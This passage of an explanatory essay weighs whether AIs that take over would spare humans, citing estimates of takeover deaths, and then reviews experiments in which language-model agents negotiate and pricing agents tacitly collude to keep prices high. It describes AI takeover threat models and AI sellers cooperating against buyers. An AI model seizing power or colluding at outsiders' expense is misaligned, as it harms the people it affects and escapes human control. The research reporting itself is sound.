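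Humans are the only example either side can cite, so neither can show how common slight kindness is among possible minds. The more practical question is how hard it is to instil in AIs. *Niceness is unnatural* allows that if human-like caring were fairly easy to instil, an AI might cooperate with people even without sharing their taste in art or humour. It might then let people use a sizable portion of the stars for their own enjoyment.

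Greenblatt estimates the danger only for cases in which misaligned AIs seize almost all power, rather than gaining it through trade. He gives about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would compensate them for doing so. He then gives about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, be locked in an industrial race with one another, or never get round to such a minor priority. Together these figures imply about a 70% chance that a small motive would exist and suffice.

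A takeover could also kill many people directly, and a slight preference for sparing them would not prevent this if killing them made the takeover safer for the AIs. Overall, Redwood Research estimates that about half of all living people would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. These are guesses by one researcher, who calls his notes low-effort. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin instead expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction, because people would fight back rather than wait for industry to destroy them.

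Even an AI that spares people may give them almost nothing else. One sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills, gains 10 units for each star it gives people to use as they like, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much utility as giving up eight million stars, so it would leave people the solar system to avoid killing them. But it would give them no other stars, because it gains more by using those itself. The reader put the chance of an AI caring even this much at no more than 10–15%.

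People might survive without getting even the basic things they want. Greenblatt notes that an AI only slightly motivated to keep people alive could boil the oceans and house people in a shelter. Preserving the Earth as well would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but it would use more than the shelter, so the AI would have to care somewhat more.

When several AIs share power, it may be enough for one of them to care about people. Suppose that sparing people and the Earth would take a billionth of all resources, and that an AI with 1% of those resources cares slightly about people. It could compensate the other AIs with a ten-millionth of what it owns. This would be a moral trade, like the minority's trade for decent treatment of digital workers. But the AIs would have to agree on it before their industries made the Earth unliveable.

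## What do experiments with negotiating AI agents show?

Companies already let language models bargain for them. Liang and Xu report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Project Deal, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, agents acting for employees traded real belongings without a human taking part in the talks. Researchers have simulated many thousands more negotiations. These negotiations offer a small-scale test of whether AIs reach agreements, whether they settle in the middle, and what happens to people outside the deal.

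### Agreement comes easily

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between pairs of language models, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. The researchers told only the buyer how strong demand for the goods was, so it could try to get better terms by hiding this. They told both sides the rules and how to calculate their profits, but not which contracts to offer or how to interpret the other side's offers.

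Liang and Xu compared the results with the game's perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does what serves it best given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly after each offer. Players who followed it would need 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98. But the models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and, leaving aside losses from delay, captured 95.4% of the greatest possible joint gain.

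When waiting shrinks the possible gain, delay wastes between 21% and 34% of it, depending on how patient the parties are. For example, if each extra round destroyed a tenth of what was left, two extra rounds would waste 19%. Liang and Xu treat these figures as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses from delay. Software can exchange offers in seconds, so the real losses may be much smaller.

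The most capable models took longer than the weakest ones (3.25 rounds versus 2.75) but captured 98.9% of the possible gain, compared with 91.0%. In 19.2% of their negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side. Such a contract isn't a compromise, since one party would have done better without it. Mid-tier models made this mistake 0.6% of the time, and the most capable models never did.

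*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against a scripted opponent instead of another AI. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, each model negotiated a single price in each of 1,800 episodes. The opponent was a program with a hidden price limit, urgency and temperament, and a language model only put its decisions into words. When a deal was possible, all but the weakest model reached one more than 93% of the time. They almost never agreed when no price could have suited both sides, so they weren't simply accepting every offer.

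When two sides negotiate only over price, any deal that suits both secures the whole joint gain, and the price determines how they split it. The models differed widely in the share of that gain they captured. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, at 99.9%, but captured only 52% of the gain on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%. The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, captured 19%, half as much as a simple rule that gave up 30% of its remaining room at each offer.

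### A deal can still waste value

Contracts with several terms are harder to get right. Suppose a customer would pay $20 extra for next-day delivery, which would cost the seller $5. A contract without next-day delivery leaves the two of them $15 worse off in total, whatever price they agree on. To find such trades, each side has to work out which terms matter more to the other than to itself.

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiations over online purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Each of five models played both the buyers and the sellers. Each agent privately knew what every term was worth to it, and had up to 20 rounds to agree on a price and on terms such as lease length or delivery speed.

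No more than 8.2% of any model's negotiations ran out of time, but the average agreement achieved only 57% to 67% of the greatest possible joint gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the Pareto frontier, where neither side can gain without the other losing, in 21.2% of its agreements, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%.

Only 8.5% of Claude's agreements and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were both efficient and fair. The fairness test was lenient. Liu and colleagues multiplied the two sides' shares of the possible gain and required a result of at least 0.20, where an equal split gives 0.25. If the two sides divided the whole gain, one could take up to about 72% and the agreement would still pass. Even so, about 60% of Claude's efficient agreements failed.

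Some of the lopsided deals may have been reasonable, since many of the tasks had several buyers or sellers. If three people want the same apartment, the landlord can expect most of the gain. Efficient deals are also harder to reach in larger markets, because the agents have to find the right partner as well as the right terms. But market size explains only a little of the waste. When Liu and colleagues counted failed talks and loss-making contracts as zero, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview achieved 52% of the possible gain in larger markets and 58% with one buyer and one seller.

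Human negotiators waste value too. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites an analysis of 32 studies of human negotiators, which found that in one in five agreements, the two sides wanted the same outcome on some issue but failed to choose it. The AI results may improve quickly. The models tested in AgenticPay were already several releases old by December 2026, and Liang and Xu's results suggest that more capable models waste less.

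### Knowing what the other side wants

The waste may have occurred because the agents didn't know each other's preferences. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. The researchers gave neither side, one side or both sides a ranked summary of what the other wanted, and ran 100 negotiations in each case. A contract with a utility of 0 is no better for an agent than walking away, and one with a utility of 1 is the agent's ideal.

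| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, though the seller's loss could be. A skilled negotiator would have used the information to trade things it didn't care about for things it did.

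The models understood the information. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers had identified the seller's main priorities with more than 70% accuracy, judging by their written reasoning. Sellers learned more slowly, but they tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, without asking for much in return. When the two sides wanted different versions of something, such as the warranty or the interior, buyers got the version they wanted in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior got almost the same price as those who didn't.

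Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give up and something to ask for before each offer. This didn't bring the agreements closer to the frontier, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20%.

TERMS-Bench revealed a similar weakness. All 13 models captured between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points less of the gain when the opponent's messages gave honest clues to its temperament. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models conceding too much to friendly opponents and coping badly with pressure. They also gave models the exact odds for each of the opponent's hidden traits. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best possible strategy.

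The buyers were copies of the same model as the generous sellers, but they used what they knew to hold out, so the sellers' generosity is not good evidence that AIs who understand others will accommodate them. The model may have learned from human text how buyers and sellers usually behave. For people who want an AI to represent them, the more practical lesson is that an AI can know exactly what both sides want and still bargain badly.

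### Is the middle price a fair price?

In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the buyer's share of the joint gain varied with the model. When both sides used the same model, buyers received an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The overall average of 53.5% looks like a fair compromise only because these tendencies partly cancel out.

Patience had a much larger effect. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. These figures explained 90% of the variation in the split that the design could account for. This fits bargaining theory, in which patience gives a party bargaining power. It also gives a company a way to bluff, by telling its agent to bargain as if the company were more patient than it is.

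Nash's solution depends only on what each side could get with and without a deal, but the models were also influenced by the first price proposed. In the car negotiations, the final price followed the first proposed price closely and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had copies of a model bargain with each other 100 times over an item. The correlation between opening and final prices, each measured by where it fell between the two sides' limits, was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

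A correlation like this could also arise if sellers opened with sensible prices and buyers quickly accepted them. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* by changing only the opening price. When the seller of a camera asked for $550, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $445 on average. When the seller asked for $520, it paid $432, and when it made the first offer, it paid $423. The older Gemini 1.0 Pro showed the same pattern. Gemini 1.5 Flash also paid less after the lower opening price, but it paid the most when it made the first offer.

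Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers' opening prices clustered on round numbers, especially 50, even though their minimum prices varied between 20 and 40. Buyers' maximums were between 60 and 80, so 50 is halfway between the two sides' limits on average, but it can be far from an equal split in a particular negotiation.

| Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Price that splits the gain equally | Seller's gain at 50 | Buyer's gain at 50 |
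|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Another of their tests also suggests that AI agents don't always split gains equally. When copies of Claude 4.5 Sonnet bargained, the seller got more of the gain if their price limits were less than about 50 apart, and the buyer got more if the limits were further apart. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the advantage switched at about 65. However, the agents didn't know each other's limits, so even two agents trying to be fair could have split the gain unequally.

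AI agents often settle near the middle, but the familiarity of numbers like 50-50 explains this at least as well as a sense of fairness does. An equal split can still help the parties avoid conflict, because both sides can easily find it. But they have to agree on whether to halve everything or only what is left after each side receives what it would get without a deal.

### When one side has the better model

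In Project Deal, people with more capable agents sold their belongings for more and bought others' for less. Ríos and colleagues found a similar pattern in an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 units as the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini. It was also the only one of six models that tended to beat its opponents as both buyer and seller.

But general ability doesn't fully predict which models gain. GPT-4.1 mini was a much worse negotiator than GPT-4.1, despite similar scores on general benchmarks. In Liang and Xu's study, Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the top models of other companies. Google's kept 48% as a seller and got 67% as a buyer. Within one family, the stronger model did slightly better. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% from a GPT-5.2 seller, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

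The way agents communicate also affects the deals they reach. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini buyers' average share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for some of Google's models shifted in favour of sellers. If people used AIs to bargain for them, seemingly minor choices about models and procedures could change what they received. They might not notice, because even a poor deal would look like a successful negotiation.

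### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Everyone who had a stake in these negotiations was a party to them. Experiments on pricing show what happens when cooperation among AIs affects people outside it. Two competing sellers face a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can win customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. When the sellers cooperate, buyers pay more.

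In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied sellers that used Q-learning, a simple way of learning by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and store the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period. It kept a table estimating how much each price would earn in the long run after each pair of past prices. After every period, it adjusted the estimate for the price it had just tried. At first it chose prices at random, and over time it increasingly chose the one with the highest estimate.

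The researchers measured cooperation between the sellers as

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The sellers' profits score 0 if they compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner of both firms would. The average score ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how the programs learned. For example, if full competition earned the sellers 100 and a monopoly earned 150, they would have made between 135 and 145. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't send each other messages.

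The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. If one seller lowered its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. When the programs couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish a price cut, they charged close to the competitive price, so the high prices weren't merely a failure to learn how to compete. When they valued the next period's profit at only 35% of the current one's, the measure fell to 0.16.

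These programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods of practice or more, and few real companies could train them for that long. Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 42 runs of 300 periods each. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit but didn't mention cooperation or reveal that its rival was an AI. The agents could see past prices but couldn't talk to each other.

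Prices were again above the competitive level, and small differences in the instructions affected how far above. Half of the runs used instructions that stressed profit and warned against undermining it, while the rest used instructions that mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. The first version led to higher prices, and the two sellers' combined profit came close to that of a monopoly. A company could therefore raise prices without intending to, and a regulator who read its instructions might find nothing suspicious.

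Fish and colleagues then tested why the agents avoided cutting prices. Each agent wrote plans for its next period, and some plans included warnings against starting a price war. The researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the agents' plans with such warnings. The agents then charged substantially more than they had before, which shows that concern about price wars helped keep prices high. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

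Sellers can also cooperate by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that each decided how much of several products to sell divided the products between them without being told to. This resembles the proposal that AIs divide the universe instead of fighting over it. The agents avoided costly competition, but their customers lost its benefits.

Cooperation among AI sellers depends heavily on how many there are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found strong cooperation among two or three patient language-model agents, with its measure of cooperation 22% and 36% above the competitive level. The measure was 11% above that level with four agents and 3% above it with five. If AIs in general behaved like this, people would be safer with many comparable AIs than with two or three.

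It is less clear whether using different kinds of AI would also protect buyers. In the same paper, language models and Q-learning programs did not sustain high prices together within 1,000 periods, because the Q-learning programs couldn't interpret the language models' attempts to cooperate. But Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the two firms used different pricing agents. Two language models from different companies would also interpret each other's behaviour far better than a language model and a Q-learning program do.

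Cooperation among the AIs did not serve others in these experiments, which are the closest available test of whether it would. The buyers still had some protection because they could refuse to buy, which limits the price even a monopolist can charge. AIs that no longer needed anything from people would not face this limit.

### Enforced deals and borrowed goals

In the negotiation experiments, a contract was final once both agents accepted it, so neither could take the payment and then refuse to deliver. The high rates of agreement therefore support the idea that AIs prefer deals to deadlock, but they are no evidence that AIs would keep their deals. The pricing agents had no contracts or outside enforcement, yet they sustained their cooperation through the threat of lower prices. The best experimental evidence that AIs can keep an understanding by themselves therefore comes from a case where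 doing so harmed outsiders.

Little was at stake in any of these tests, since an agent that walked away only lost a sale. Agents couldn't attack or threaten their opponents or seize what they wanted, so the experiments didn't measure how agents behave when one of them has a strong alternative to peaceful agreement. In the resource-division example, such an alternative sharply cut the human share.

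The researchers also chose the agents' goals. An agent told to maximise profit can be expected to look for high prices, so its behaviour doesn't show what an AI would want for itself. Companies could give their agents other instructions, but any goal that sellers could serve better by keeping prices high together would have given them the same reason to cooperate at buyers' expense.

The agents also could not read each other's code or use an intermediary that both trusted. Yang and Nyarko's experiment with people suggests what an intermediary could add. The 344 participants negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, after a pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised agreement, which took effect only if both accepted.

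Both sides accepted the revision in 87% of these pairs. It rarely changed the price, and usually added other terms that helped one or both sides. A buyer with an urgent deadline has a reason to hide it until the price is fixed, because the seller could demand more. After that, the buyer can reveal the deadline safely, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. Participants with the intermediary were also more satisfied with their agreements, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that difference may come from having a second chance to improve the deal, which the other pairs didn't get.

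AIs could use a trusted intermediary to find the trades that the agents in AgenticPay missed. Competing sellers could use one too, and if they could also sign a binding contract, they could agree on the monopoly price at once without needing to threaten each other with a price war.
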